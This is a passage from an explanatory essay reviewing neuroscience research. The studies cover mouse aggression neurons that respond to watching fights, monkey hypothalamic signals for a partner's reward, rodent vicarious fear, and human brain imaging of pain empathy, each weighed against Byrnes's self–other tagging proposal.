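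Vinograd and colleagues' results don't rule out a tag within the VMHvl that marks whose attack it is. They tested whether a signal learned in one condition (fighting or watching) also worked in the other, which shows what the two conditions have in common. Finding a tag would require training a program to distinguish a mouse's own attacks from attacks it watches. Suppose one neuron fires ten times a second in both cases, while another fires eight times a second during the mouse's own attack and twice a second during someone else's. Both neurons respond to attacks, but only the second distinguishes whose attack it is. A program that used only the first neuron would work equally well in both conditions, even though the second carries the tag.

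About 30% of the neurons that contributed to the slow state differed between fighting and watching. The statistical model explained 84.7% of the variation in activity during fighting but only 67.2% during watching. Some of the remaining variation might show whose attack it is, but it could also reflect noisier responses to a fight on the other side of a panel.

Fighting activates these neurons through smell and watching activates them through sight, so the two could also be distinguishable before the signals reach the VMHvl. Other parts of the brain could use that difference to tell them apart even if the VMHvl did not. This could work for a mouse watching a fight through a divider, but it would not help a person who imagines Zoe's anger and then his own, since neither depends on smell or sight.

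These findings also limit where Byrnes's gate could be. He proposes that the hypothalamus or brainstem uses the signal of another's anger only while the conspecific flag is on. But the flag should be on both when a mouse fights and when it watches two others fight, so the flag alone can't distinguish these cases. To distinguish them, Byrnes's model would also need the withdrawal of attention from the body, which neither study measured.

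### Mirroring or arousal

Watching a fight might make the watcher aggressive, in which case the VMHvl neurons would be representing its own state rather than the other mouse's aggression. The brain would then not need to tag the aggression as another mouse's.

If the watchers were becoming aggressive, one would expect the long-lasting activity that Vinograd and colleagues found. They had also chosen males that readily attacked other males, and scattered bedding from the attacker's cage in the arena where the fights took place. The panel in front of the watchers had holes, so they could probably smell another aggressive male. In *Hypothalamic control of male aggression-seeking behavior*, Falkner, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) found that the VMHvl is active while males seek out fights. A watcher that wanted to join the fight might show similar activity. Mimica suggests that some of the Stanford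 neurons represent this aggression-seeking.

The Stanford controls make arousal less likely to be the whole explanation. An aroused mouse should stay aroused for a while after it turns away from a fight, but the activity occurred only while the watcher was facing the fighters. This dependence on facing the fight seems to conflict with the slow state in the other experiment. The two groups may have looked at different neurons, since those that contribute most to the slow state make up only about 20–25% of the VMHvl neurons that Vinograd and colleagues studied. Some VMHvl neurons could respond to what the watcher sees, while others represent how aggressive it has become.

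Shah offered another interpretation, that the neurons assess "What kind of aggressive situation am I in?" Evidence from defeated mice fits this. *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus* reports that 100 of 246 VMHvl neurons became more active and stayed that way while an aggressive male was defeating the mouse. So VMHvl activity doesn't always mean a mouse is attacking or wants to attack. A mouse watching a dangerous male through a panel might show similar activity because it feels threatened.

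Vinograd and colleagues put the aggressive male in the arena a minute before the first intruder, and the slow activity rose when the intruder arrived, so the aggressive male's presence alone was not enough to explain the rise. They left him in the arena after removing the first intruder but took him out after the second. The activity seemed to fade faster the second time, so his presence may have helped to keep it going.

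Female mice would provide a useful test because, according to Bai, the equivalent neurons do not trigger attacks in them. If these neurons still responded to fights between other mice, the response would be harder to explain as the watcher's own aggression. A neuroscientist quoted in Careaga's *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* proposed looking for a sex difference, and suggested that if only males have the mirror neurons, the neurons may reflect males' higher baseline aggression. Researchers could also record from males that never attack, or test whether a watcher's VMHvl activity predicts its aggression toward the next intruder it meets.

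### How social setting controls attack

Artificially activating VMHvl neurons doesn't always make a mouse attack. In *Social control of hypothalamus-mediated male aggression* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2017), Shah's laboratory gave male mice a drug that activated their progesterone-receptor neurons. Males living alone first rattled their tails at an intruder after an average of 38 seconds with the drug, compared with 239 seconds without it, and did so about 21 times instead of 6.5. At low doses, males mated with females or both mated with and attacked them, while at high doses they only attacked. Moderate activity in these neurons is therefore compatible with behaviour other than fighting, which might partly explain why watching a fight doesn't lead straight to an attack.

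Popular Science's *Scientists know how to make mice angry* reports a different result in males that lived with other males. When the researchers activated the neurons, these males still defended their own cage but did not attack in another male's cage. After Yang and colleagues disabled pheromone sensing in such males, activating the neurons could make them attack there too.

| Male's housing | Location | Pheromone sensing | Neurons activated by drug | Response to another male |
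|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Own cage | Normal | No | Often attacks |
| Alone | Own cage | Disabled | No | Rarely attacks |
| Alone | Own cage | Disabled | Yes | Usually attacks |
| With other males | Own cage | Normal | Yes | Attacks |
| With other males | Another male's cage | Normal | Yes | Does not attack |
| With other males | Another male's cage | Disabled | Yes | Can attack |

Pheromones have opposite effects in this table. A solitary male in his own cage normally needs to smell an intruder before he will attack, but smell prevents attack in a male that lives with others and is visiting another male's cage. If the brain simply added up reasons to attack, the smell of another male would have to increase the total in one setting and reduce it in the other. Yang and colleagues' modelling also suggested that the brain combines these factors in a more complicated way than addition.

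The gate could be downstream of the VMHvl, where other cells would not respond to its signal in the wrong setting. It could also be on the VMHvl neurons, if inhibition from elsewhere counteracts the drug. Either way, the gate depends on the situation, such as whether the mouse is in its own cage or another mouse's. It doesn't necessarily distinguish the mouse's own aggression from another mouse's, although the brain could use the same circuit for both distinctions.

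A gate downstream of the VMHvl could plausibly be in the midbrain. In 2020, Annegret Falkner, Dayu Lin and others reported that neurons in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain area that receives signals from the VMHvl, are more selective for the attack itself than VMHvl neurons are. If the periaqueductal gray neurons are inactive while a mouse watches a fight and its VMHvl neurons are active, something between the two areas must be blocking the signal. If they are active too, the gate must be further along the pathway, or the signal may be too weak to cause an attack.

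The brain may also control threats and attacks separately. Neuroscience News' *Aggression Switch* describes a 2026 experiment on a pathway from another part of the hypothalamus, the lateral hypothalamus, to the dorsal raphe nucleus in the brainstem. In male mice, activating this pathway increased biting without changing threat displays, and inhibiting it reduced biting. A mouse watching a fight may therefore be reacting aggressively even if it doesn't bite, so researchers need to measure threats such as tail-rattling separately.

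### Watching a familiar attacker

Watching a fight can also change how a mouse behaves later. In *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala*, Adjei, Qasem and colleagues (2025) placed a male behind a clear divider with holes while another male, either a stranger or one it had lived with since birth, met an intruder for ten minutes. Thirty minutes later, the researchers put a new intruder in with the watcher.

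Watching a familiar male attack made the watchers more aggressive. About 93% of them attacked their own intruder, compared with 33% of those whose familiar companion had not attacked. Watching a stranger attack did not make them more aggressive. Among familiar pairs, how long the first male fought accounted for about 39% of the variation in how quickly the watcher attacked and 14% of the variation in how long it fought. Among strangers, it accounted for less than 1% of either.

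The researchers traced the effect to the medial amygdala, which processes smells and other social cues. Excitatory neurons in its posterior–ventral part became more active when a mouse watched a familiar male attack, but not when the attacker was a stranger. Using light to inhibit these neurons only while the mice watched almost eliminated the later increase in aggression. Every mouse in the inhibited group attacked for less time than every control, although the two groups totaled only 17 mice.

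The experiments that used a drug are less convincing. The researchers gave the neurons one of two artificial receptors, so that the same drug inhibited them in some mice and activated them in others. Inhibiting the neurons delayed the watchers' attacks but did not clearly reduce the time they spent attacking. Activating them made mice more aggressive after they had watched a stranger, but the increase was not significantly larger than the drug's effect in control mice without the receptor. Adjei and colleagues acknowledge that activating these neurons could make mice more aggressive regardless of what they had seen. In both experiments, the researchers gave the drug before the mice watched, and it probably still affected them during their own fights, whereas the light was on only while they were watching.

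The medial amygdala sends many connections to the VMHvl, so it could provide information about who is fighting. This fits Byrnes's view that the amygdala learns which situations should trigger innate reactions, since a mouse has to learn which individuals it has lived with. But Adjei and colleagues did not record from the VMHvl, so their results don't show whether familiarity changes the mirror response there. Their method also measured the combined activity of many amygdala neurons, so it could not show whether the same cells are active when a mouse fights and when it watches.

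Adjei and colleagues suggest that the Stanford mice did not become more aggressive after watching because the fighters were probably strangers to them. But according to Bai, the Stanford researchers never investigated how watching affected the mice, so the mice may in fact have become more aggressive. Even so, watching a stranger may activate the VMHvl without activating the medial amygdala enough to affect later behaviour. To test this, researchers would need to record from both areas in the same mice while they watched familiar and unfamiliar males fight.

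The watchers later attacked a new intruder of the same strain as the one their companion had attacked. This intruder had done nothing to them, so their behaviour looks more like catching the companion's aggression than like reciprocal anger, which would be aimed at the aggressor. However, the experiment did not give them a choice between the intruder and the companion.

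## Neurons that signal another animal's reward or fear

A mouse's attack neurons respond to other mice's fights as well as its own. Some neurons in monkeys are more selective. Their activity changes with another monkey's chance of a reward but not with the monkey's own. Atsushi Noritake, Taihei Ninomiya and Masaki Isoda studied these neurons in *Social reward monitoring and valuation in the macaque brain* (2018), and later found them in the hypothalamus too. Their task uses water and doesn't involve anger, but it lets experimenters change one monkey's chance of a reward while holding the other's constant, which is hard to do in a fight.

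### Two monkeys and one supply of water

Researchers recorded from the brain of one of two macaques that sat facing each other, 1.1 metres apart, with a screen lying flat between them. On each trial a picture appeared for one second. The partner then got either water or nothing, and a second later the recorded monkey got either water or nothing. In one block of trials, three pictures signalled a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of water for the recorded monkey, while its partner's chance was always 20%. In the other block, three different pictures signalled varying chances for the partner, while the recorded monkey's stayed at 20%. The researchers measured how much the recorded monkey licked its spout while the picture was on the screen, before either animal got any water.

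The monkey licked more when its own chance of reward was higher, and less when its partner's chance was higher, even though its own chance hadn't changed.

The two monkeys never got water on the same trial, so the partner's outcome affected what the recorded monkey could expect next. If the partner's chance of water was 75%, it missed out on a quarter of trials, and the recorded monkey got water on 80% of those. If the partner's chance was 25%, it missed out on three-quarters of trials, and the recorded monkey got water on about 27% of those. Either way, the recorded monkey got water on 20% of all trials, so the partner's better odds did not reduce its overall chance. Noritake, Ninomiya and Isoda (2020), in *Representation of distinct reward variables for self and other*, add that the effect on licking depended on this scarcity and on the partner's outcome coming first. The monkeys may therefore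 have been reacting to competition for water, and might not mind another animal's good fortune in general.

The recorded monkey seems to have responded to the prospect of another animal getting water, and not just to the low tone that accompanied the partner's water. The recorded monkey never got water on a trial with that tone, so it could have learned to dislike pictures that predicted the tone. To test this, the researchers replaced the partner with a bottle that collected the water in an empty chair. The recorded monkey's licking no longer fell as the bottle's chance of water rose. When the partner stayed in its chair but had no spout, the effect was much weaker or absent.

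Many experiments lack a control with an inanimate partner. Ferrucci, Nougaret and colleagues (2021), in *Dedicated Representation of Others in the Macaque Frontal Cortex*, warn that a signal that seems to represent another animal's action may only reflect that the observer is keeping still. An inanimate partner can reveal this, because the observer keeps still then too.

In a press release, the researchers' institute, the National Institute for Physiological Sciences (2018), described the monkeys' behaviour as envy and reported that they showed no signs of it in the control conditions. But licking shows how much a monkey wants or expects its own water, not how it feels about its partner. Noritake's group later left open whether the brain circuit involved has anything to do with envy.

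### Separate signals and a combined value

*Social Subjective Value in the Primate Midbrain* (Dal Monte et al., 2018) describes two kinds of neurons found in the medial prefrontal cortex (MPFC) in the 2018 recordings. "Self-type" neurons tracked the monkey's own chance of getting water, and "partner-type" neurons tracked the partner's. Both kinds responded much less to the pictures when there was no partner.

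The team also recorded from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Most of these become more active when a reward, or a cue that predicts one, is better than expected. In this task their activity, like the monkey's licking, rose with the monkey's own chance of water and fell as its partner's chance rose. Schultz (2019) concludes in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* that dopamine neurons respond to other animals' rewards as well as their own animal's, but signal only the value of those rewards to their own animal.

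Combining the two chances discards the information about whose reward has changed. A simple formula, which is not the researchers' own, shows why:

value = own chance − 0.2 × partner's chance

If a monkey has a 20% chance of reward and its partner has a 75% chance, the value is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. If the monkey's chance is 10% and its partner's is 25%, the value is also 0.05 (0.10 − 0.05). The brain needs to distinguish the two animals to calculate this value, but a brain area that received only the result couldn't determine whether the monkey's own prospects were poor or its partner's were good.

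In the 2020 study, Noritake and colleagues recorded from 379 neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, which helps control arousal and the pursuit of rewards. This region is separate from the one that drives attack in mice. From about 150 to 450 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the activity of 139 neurons varied with the monkey's own chance of water. Of these, 29 also varied with the partner's chance, in the opposite direction. Across all 379 neurons, the more a neuron's activity rose with the monkey's own chance, the more it tended to fall with the partner's (a correlation of −0.43). At this stage, the hypothalamus as a whole seemed to represent the combined value.

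By 700 to 1,000 milliseconds, this pattern had disappeared. 52 neurons followed only the monkey's own chance, and 66 followed only its partner's. Another 15 represented the combined value, and eight responded to both animals' chances in the same direction, as a mirror neuron would. The monkeys looked at the screen more during this later period and rarely at their partner, so a shift in attention does not explain the change.

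Of the 29 neurons that represented the combined value early on, ten later followed only the partner's chance and four only the monkey's own. This complicates the idea that the brain can tell whose state it is representing from which neurons are active. A cell that received signals from one of these neurons would also need information about when they arrived.

The order is also surprising, because the separate signals for the two animals appeared after the value signal. One would expect them first if the hypothalamus calculated the value from them. The hypothalamus might combine the cortex's signals as soon as they arrive, or it might receive a value that another area has already calculated. The later signals could have a different purpose, such as preparing the monkey for whichever animal is about to get water.

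A neuron that seems to represent another animal's reward may also represent the observer's own loss. *An Emerging Field of Primate Social Neurophysiology* describes an experiment in which a monkey could give juice to itself, another monkey or neither. In one part of the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, most neurons responded whenever the choosing monkey got no juice, whether or not the other monkey got any. The partner-type neurons in the hypothalamus are harder to explain this way, because their activity did not change with the monkey's own chance of water, as a signal of its own loss should.

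The hypothalamic signals may come from the MPFC. After the picture appeared, the electrical response began at a median of 89 milliseconds in the MPFC and 188 milliseconds in the hypothalamus. Past MPFC activity also helped predict hypothalamic activity better than past hypothalamic activity helped predict MPFC activity. However, a third area that sent signals to both and reached the MPFC first could produce the same pattern.

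To test whether the hypothalamus affected the monkeys' behaviour, the team used the drug muscimol to silence neurons in the lateral hypothalamus on one side of the brain. Licking then depended less on either animal's chance of water. The partner's chance no longer had a statistically significant effect, while the monkey's own still had a weak one. Isoda said in a release from the National Institute for Physiological Sciences (2020) that it was as if the monkeys no longer processed what they saw as a social situation. This is too strong, because the drug also made them less sensitive to their own chance of water. As the researchers acknowledge, the partner's chance had a smaller effect to begin with, so that effect would have disappeared first even if the drug had weakened both equally.

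### Silencing the route from cortex to hypothalamus

Noritake, Ninomiya and colleagues (2023), in *Chemogenetic dissection of a prefrontal-hypothalamic circuit for socially subjective reward valuation*, directly tested the route from the MPFC to the lateral hypothalamus. They injected one virus into the lateral hypothalamus, where it entered the ends of nerve fibres and travelled back to their cell bodies. They injected a second virus into the MPFC, carrying a gene for an artificial receptor. The gene works only in cells that also contain the first virus, so only MPFC neurons with fibres ending in the hypothalamus produced the receptor. An injection of the drug DCZ then temporarily silenced those neurons.

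Two monkeys, P and A, did the water task with the same partner. They received DCZ on six days and a control injection without it on six others, alternating between the two. The table shows how strongly licking correlated with each animal's chance of water. A correlation of 1 would mean that licking always rose with the chance, −1 that it always fell as the chance rose, and 0 that the two had no consistent relationship.

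| Monkey | Whose chance of water varied | Control injection | Pathway silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Its own | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| P | Its partner's | −0.09 | 0.02 |
| A | Its own | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| A | Its partner's | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Silencing the pathway removed the partner's influence on monkey P and reduced it in monkey A. Neither monkey became less sensitive to its own chance.

These effects are small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two rankings have in common. Before the silencing, the partner's chance accounted for about 0.8% of the variation in monkey P's licking and 0.25% in monkey A's. The monkeys' own chances accounted for only about 1% in monkey P and 1.4% in monkey A. Licking varies a great deal from one trial to the next, so the researchers needed more than a thousand trials per condition for monkey P and more than three thousand for monkey A to measure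 these effects.

The result for monkey A is weaker in another way, because its partner's chance still had a statistically significant effect after the silencing. Directly comparing licking with and without the silencing gives better evidence. For each condition, the researchers calculated how much more the monkey licked when its partner's chance was 25% than when it was 75%. In both monkeys, this difference was significantly smaller when the pathway was silenced (P = 0.0025 for monkey P and 0.015 for monkey A). The corresponding difference for the monkeys' own chances did not change significantly.

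Monkeys in the 2020 and 2023 studies were about equally sensitive to their partners, but the researchers described the results differently because of the number of trials. In 2020, one monkey's correlation with its partner's chance of reward was −0.033 after muscimol. This was not significant in 2,880 trials, and the researchers described the partner's influence as eliminated. In 2023, monkey A's correlation of −0.03 was significant in 3,408 trials, so they described the partner's influence as reduced.

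The controls were incomplete. Noritake and colleagues report no test of DCZ in monkeys without the receptor. Monkey P's control injection also lacked the drug's solvent, and the people who collected and analysed the data knew which condition was which. But if the drug or solvent had made the monkeys drowsy or less interested in water, their response to their own chance of getting it should have weakened too. The silencing also didn't consistently change how long the monkeys looked at the pictures, or significantly change how long they looked at a partner that was getting water.

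Recordings from monkey P suggest that the silencing worked as intended. Activity in the two areas became less coordinated at low frequencies just after the picture appeared. When the partner's chance varied, MPFC activity also predicted hypothalamic activity less well.

### Information about a partner without a tag on its feelings

The recordings showed that the hypothalamus contains information about another animal's reward. The silencing experiment adds causal evidence that some of this information comes from the MPFC, by a route that information about the monkey's own reward doesn't need. If both kinds of information depended equally on that route, silencing it should have made the monkeys less sensitive to both rewards. Muscimol in the hypothalamus did make them less sensitive to both, so the hypothalamus seems to use both kinds of information.

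The routes may be only partly separate. Noritake and colleagues suggest that other areas can relay information about the monkey's own reward when the direct path is blocked, so the path may normally carry information about both its own reward and the other monkey's. DCZ also silences whole neurons, so if the affected neurons had branches to other areas, such as the midbrain, silencing those branches could account for some of the change in licking.

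Researchers are also unsure what the pathway signals. When Kay Tye and colleagues activated the equivalent neurons in mice competing with a cage mate for rewards, the mice won more often. Tye's group proposed that the pathway carries information about social rank. Noritake's group suggests that the activation may have made the mice expect their rival to be rewarded, and so compete harder. Rank and reward are hard to separate because dominant animals usually eat first.

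None of this shows that the brain tags a simulated emotion. A monkey could learn that a picture predicts water for its partner just as it might learn that a picture predicts a flash of light, without representing how the partner will feel. Very few of the hypothalamic neurons changed their firing in the same direction for both animals' rewards, so there was little shared activity that would need a tag to identify whose reward it signaled.

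The effect of the silencing also suggests that the pathway does more than label a reward as the partner's. If the monkey represented its partner's reward with its own reward circuits and the pathway only added that label, silencing the pathway should have made the monkey mistake its partner's chance of reward for its own and lick more as that chance rose. Instead, monkey P became indifferent to its partner's chance, and monkey A still licked slightly less when that chance was high. They seem to have lost information about the partner's reward, or the means of acting on it.

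The results partly fit Byrnes's proposal. He suspects the predictor that responds to other people's feelings is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex, and here a signal from the MPFC changes how the hypothalamus responds to another animal's situation. His compassion/spite circuit would explain the reduced licking if the monkeys regarded their partners as rivals. In that case, a partner the monkey liked should have the opposite effect, at least when water isn't scarce. The pairs in the 2020 study were not cage mates, and the researchers had not established which monkey was dominant, so the data can't show whether this is true.

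Byrnes's predictor learns from an animal's own feelings and then responds to someone else's, so its neurons should be active for both, but the MPFC neurons in these experiments were mostly active for one or the other. If the cortex already separates the two animals and passes that distinction on to the hypothalamus, the hypothalamus has less need for its own flag. Byrnes could reply that a monkey may learn separate signals over thousands of trials with the same few pictures, but would still need the flag when it sees an unfamiliar animal in an unfamiliar situation.

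Byrnes's account needs some way to prevent other people's experiences from retraining how a person responds to their own, and separate neurons could also help with this. Noritake and Isoda (2025), in *The macaque medial prefrontal cortex simultaneously represents self and others’ reward prediction*, showed two monkeys the same pictures, which predicted different rewards for each monkey. Some MPFC neurons signalled that the monkey's own outcome was better than expected, others signalled that it was worse, and two further groups did the same for the partner's outcome. With separate error signals, the brain could correct its expectations about the partner without changing what the monkey expects for itself. But these signals are in the cortex, and Byrnes's problem concerns predictors that learn from signals in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

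### Fear and pain in rodents

When a mouse or rat watches another receive electric shocks, it often freezes, as it would if it were afraid itself. This looks more like emotional contagion than imitation. *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* reports that observers freeze more overall when their companion is more frightened, but not at the same moments as the companion, and that they don't copy its jumps when the shocks arrive.

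Contagion doesn't require a tag marking whose feeling it is. If another rat's fear means that danger is near, the observer should be afraid too, and it matters little whose fear came first. *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* found that the observer's behaviour also affects the rat that receives the shocks, even when the two rats are unfamiliar and from different strains.

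Some neurons in the rat's anterior cingulate cortex seem to signal both the rat's own pain and another rat's. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found neurons there that responded both when a laser caused the rat pain and when it saw another rat receive shocks. Most did not respond to a sound the rat had learned to fear, so they weren't responding to anything frightening in general. Deactivating the area made rats freeze less when they saw another rat shocked, but not when they heard the sound.

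Carrillo and colleagues also trained a computer program to estimate the intensity of a shock given to one rat from the activity of neurons in a rat watching it. The program could then estimate the intensity of the observer's own pain. As with the mouse neurons for fighting, this overlap doesn't rule out a tag.

The signals are more mixed in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex of mice, a lower part of the same inner surface of the frontal lobe. *Ventromedial prefrontal neurons represent self-states shaped by vicarious fear in male mice* (Huang, Chung and colleagues, 2023) reports on 355 neurons imaged in four male mice as each watched another mouse receive a two-second shock every ten seconds. Fifteen neurons became more active during the shocks and 28 became less active. Activity rose with the observer's own freezing in 44 neurons and fell with it in 65.

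Neurons that became more active when the other mouse was shocked were usually less active when the observer froze, and neurons that the shocks suppressed were usually more active when it froze. Huang and colleagues conclude that single neurons represent the other mouse's state and the observer's own at the same time.

Part of this link could come from the observers' movements. Observers froze less during each two-second shock, so a neuron that responded only to the observer's own movement would also have seemed to respond to the shocks. Another experiment suggests that movement does not explain the whole link. When the researchers blocked signals from the anterior cingulate cortex, similar proportions of neurons still responded to shocks or followed freezing, but the neurons that the shocks activated were no longer linked to freezing in the same way. Blocking signals from the basolateral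 amygdala, which is important for learned fear, disrupted the link for the neurons that the shocks suppressed.

These neurons combine another mouse's shock with the observer's own freezing, whereas the rat neurons Carrillo and colleagues found respond to both the observer's own pain and another rat's. Huang and colleagues didn't record the neurons while the observer itself received shocks, so the experiment can't show whether the cells represent fear in a form that would need a tag to mark whose fear it is.

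Different responses to another animal's fear may depend on different pathways in the brain. When Huang and colleagues silenced the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the observers froze as much as before but spent less time away from the mouse receiving the shocks. Silencing only the fibres from the cingulate cortex or the amygdala made the observers move further away instead. The researchers suggest that these fibres normally restrain escape through inhibitory cells.

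Freezing seems to depend more on the route from the anterior cingulate cortex to the basolateral amygdala. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2018 study by Allsop and colleagues found that cingulate neurons projecting along this route responded preferentially to what a mouse had learned about danger from another mouse. Like the monkeys' pathway to the hypothalamus, this one carries social information from the cortex to a deeper structure. In the mice, though, the observer reacts like the other animal, so the pathway could pass on fear without marking whose it is.

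The difference between separate neurons in monkeys and shared ones in rodents may be due more to the tasks than to the species. The monkeys competed for water, so one animal's gain was bad for the other, while a shock to one rodent is bad for both. Noritake's group makes a similar point about the monkey amygdala. Neurons there often respond to a partner's reward as they do to the monkey's own, but the experiments that found this didn't make the animals compete for a limited supply. Recording from the same neurons while two monkeys compete for water and then while they share it would test this explanation.

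### Amygdala neurons that predict a partner's choice

Of these studies, the closest match to simulation concerns decisions. In 2019 Grabenhorst and colleagues recorded from the amygdala while monkeys learned by watching a partner choose between objects. According to Noritake and colleagues, some neurons signalled the monkey's own choices and others signalled its prediction of the partner's choice. Many amygdala neurons also represented the value of a reward in the same way for both animals.

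While a monkey watched its partner, the activity of some of its neurons resembled the steps of a decision, from valuing the objects to choosing between them, as simulation theory predicts. Recordings alone can't show how the monkey arrived at its prediction, so the activity may instead reflect a prediction based only on the partner's past behaviour.

The amygdala could produce these signals by combining an input that represents an object's value, regardless of who is choosing, with one that indicates whose turn it is. A neuron that fired only when an object was valuable and the partner was choosing would represent the partner's likely choice. Byrnes's gate would combine a feeling with the flag in the same way.

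These neurons may not have fixed roles. Báez-Mendoza, Vázquez and colleagues (2021), in *Neuronal Circuits for Social Decision-Making and Their Clinical Implications*, note that the same amygdala neurons can join different groups of cells that combine social and non-social information. Cells that receive their signals might therefore need the pattern of activity across many neurons to distinguish the animal's own choice from another's.

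If the amygdala treated emotions the same way, it could combine a shared signal for anger with information about who is angry, and send the hypothalamus a signal specific to other people's anger. The amygdala would still have to learn which patterns in the cortex represent other people, and Byrnes's flag could provide the training signal.

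## Human brain imaging, stimulation and lesion studies

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they can't sort human cells into self and partner types as Noritake's group did in monkeys. Most of the human evidence comes from brain scans, and much of it concerns pain, because experimenters can deliver it in measured amounts and ask people how much it hurts.

### Feeling pain and seeing it

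In 2004, Tania Singer and colleagues reported that some of the same brain areas respond to one's own pain and to other people's, and many studies have replicated this finding. The overlap is mainly in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the middle part of the cingulate cortex. Researchers disagree about whether the overlap means that people understand another person's pain by partly re-creating it.

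Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016), in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, tested this interpretation with 28 volunteers. On some trials they heated the volunteer's left forearm or foot to 46, 47 or 48°C. On others the volunteer looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined the injuries happening to their own body. The volunteers rated the pain after every trial, and the average ratings for heat and pictures were about the same.

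Instead of asking which regions became active, the researchers looked for patterns across the brain that rose and fell with the amount of pain. Such a pattern gives a weight to each voxel, a small cube of tissue in the scan. The weight is positive if more activity there goes with more pain, and negative if it goes with less. The score for a scan is:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here, a is the activity in a voxel and w is its weight. For the volunteers' own pain, the researchers used a pattern from earlier work. For the pictures, they derived a new pattern from 27 volunteers at a time and tested it on the one left out. The table shows how often each pattern gave the higher score to the more painful of two conditions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

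| Pattern | Strong or weak heat | Severe or mild injury in pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Own pain | 100% | 32% |
| Pain in pictures | 64% | 100% |

Neither 32% nor 64% differed significantly from guessing. The own-pain pattern depended most on the insula, the cingulate and an area that processes bodily sensation. The picture pattern depended on the amygdala and on cortical areas that people use to think about other minds, including the TPJ. When Krishnan and colleagues looked only at the parts of the insula and cingulate where the two kinds of pain overlapped, a pattern trained on one kind still could not predict the other.

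Both findings can be true because a region's average activity can be the same in two situations while the activity is distributed differently within it. Suppose a region has two voxels. The volunteer's own pain raises activity by 3 in the first and 1 in the second, while a picture of an injury raises it by 1 in the first and 3 in the second. The average rises by 2 each time, so a map of active regions shows an overlap. But a pattern that weights the first voxel by +1 and the second by −1 gives a score of +2 for the volunteer's own pain and −2 for the picture.

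The overlapping activity may also have little to do with pain. The insula and cingulate are among the regions most often active in brain scans, whatever the task. Krishnan and colleagues note that parts of the cingulate thought to encode pain can become active even in people born unable to feel it. Anything unpleasant or attention-grabbing might activate these regions.

In the main experiment, the volunteers imagined the pictured injuries happening to themselves, so the two patterns may distinguish felt pain from imagined pain rather than one's own pain from another person's. Krishnan and colleagues also tested 15 people who only observed the pictures. The own-pain pattern responded more to electric shocks than to pictures in all 15. The picture pattern responded more to pictures on average, but it did so in only 73% of the participants, which was not significantly better than chance. The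 researchers also acknowledge that their method was not the most sensitive way to find shared activity. Training one pattern on both kinds of pain at once would be better.

These results are evidence against the idea that seeing someone in pain produces a fainter copy of one's own pain across the brain. If it did, the own-pain pattern should have grown stronger with the severity of the injuries. The results are less of a problem for Byrnes's account, which requires only a weak, brief response in some circuit that learned from one's own pain. A pattern covering the whole brain could easily miss such a response.

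As many as a quarter of people report feeling other people's pain, according to Li, Racey and colleagues (2025) in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*. Some feel it in the same part of the body as the injured person, while others feel a more general, emotional pain. Li and colleagues recruited 20 people of each kind ("responders") and 25 who felt no such pain. In the scanner, an arrow showed whether the participant or the experimenter would get a shock, and one, two or three lightning bolts showed how strong it was. The experimenter never got any shocks, though participants tended to believe she did.

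Li and colleagues expected the responders' pain regions to be more active when the experimenter appeared to get a shock, but found no significant difference between the groups. A computer program trained to tell the participant's trials from the experimenter's by finer patterns of brain activity was less accurate for responders, so their brain activity seems to differ less between the two.

This result needs replication. The study could reliably detect only group differences that explained at least 14% of the variation, and this difference explained about 12%. Some responders also needed less current to reach the same level of pain, and the weaker shocks could have made their own trials less distinctive. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how well a program could detect the participants' own pain.

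Another program, trained to detect when the experimenter was supposedly in pain, did no better than guessing in any of the eight regions tested. Oddly, it could detect the participants' own pain in all eight. Two or three lightning bolts meant pain in both conditions, so the program may have learned to detect a weak brain response to the bolts' importance, which a real shock then strengthened. A program trained on the participants' own pain could detect the experimenter's in three regions, whereas Krishnan and colleagues found no such transfer. Li and colleagues used the same kind of pain for both people, which may have made shared activity easier to find.

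Researchers can test more directly whether a person's own pain and empathy for someone else's pain share a mechanism by changing how much pain people feel. In 2015, Rütgen and colleagues reported that a placebo painkiller, a treatment with no active drug, also reduced empathy for other people's pain. Li and colleagues mention that drugs that block the body's opioid system affect brain responses to both kinds of pain. These findings are hard to explain if the two kinds of pain have completely independent mechanisms. But a placebo might make all unpleasant experiences milder. Even if it acted on a shared pain circuit, the brain would still need some way to tell whose pain the circuit was representing.

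People born unable to feel pain offer a natural test of Byrnes's claim that a circuit learns from one's own pain and then responds to other people's. Li and colleagues cite evidence that these people greatly underestimate others' pain when there are no emotional cues, and that brain areas linked to empathy respond less in them than in other people. Both findings would be expected if the circuit had never received its training signal. But theory-theory also predicts them, since someone who has never felt pain knows less about what causes it. The patients also seem to rely on emotional cues, which suggests that there is another way to recognise pain.

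Electrodes inside the skull can show how quickly the brain responds to another person's pain. Doctors implant them in people with epilepsy to find where seizures start, and some patients volunteer for experiments. Davis, Kana and Szaflarski (2025), in *Intracranial Recordings in Epilepsy*, describe a study of 22 patients who looked at painful and harmless scenes. Activity changed first in the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, and then in the insula at about 120 milliseconds, the cingulate at 180 and the amygdala at 370. This order fits Byrnes's view that the amygdala responds to what the cortex represents. But the study compared painful scenes with harmless ones, so it can't show whether the patients' own pain would have activated the same sites.

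### Learning signals that identify a person

People usually perceive their own pain and another person's through different senses. Ereira, Dolan and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Agent-specific learning signals for self–other distinction during mentalising*, avoided this difference by having people learn from the same kind of picture for themselves and for someone else. They tested 38 adults with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head.

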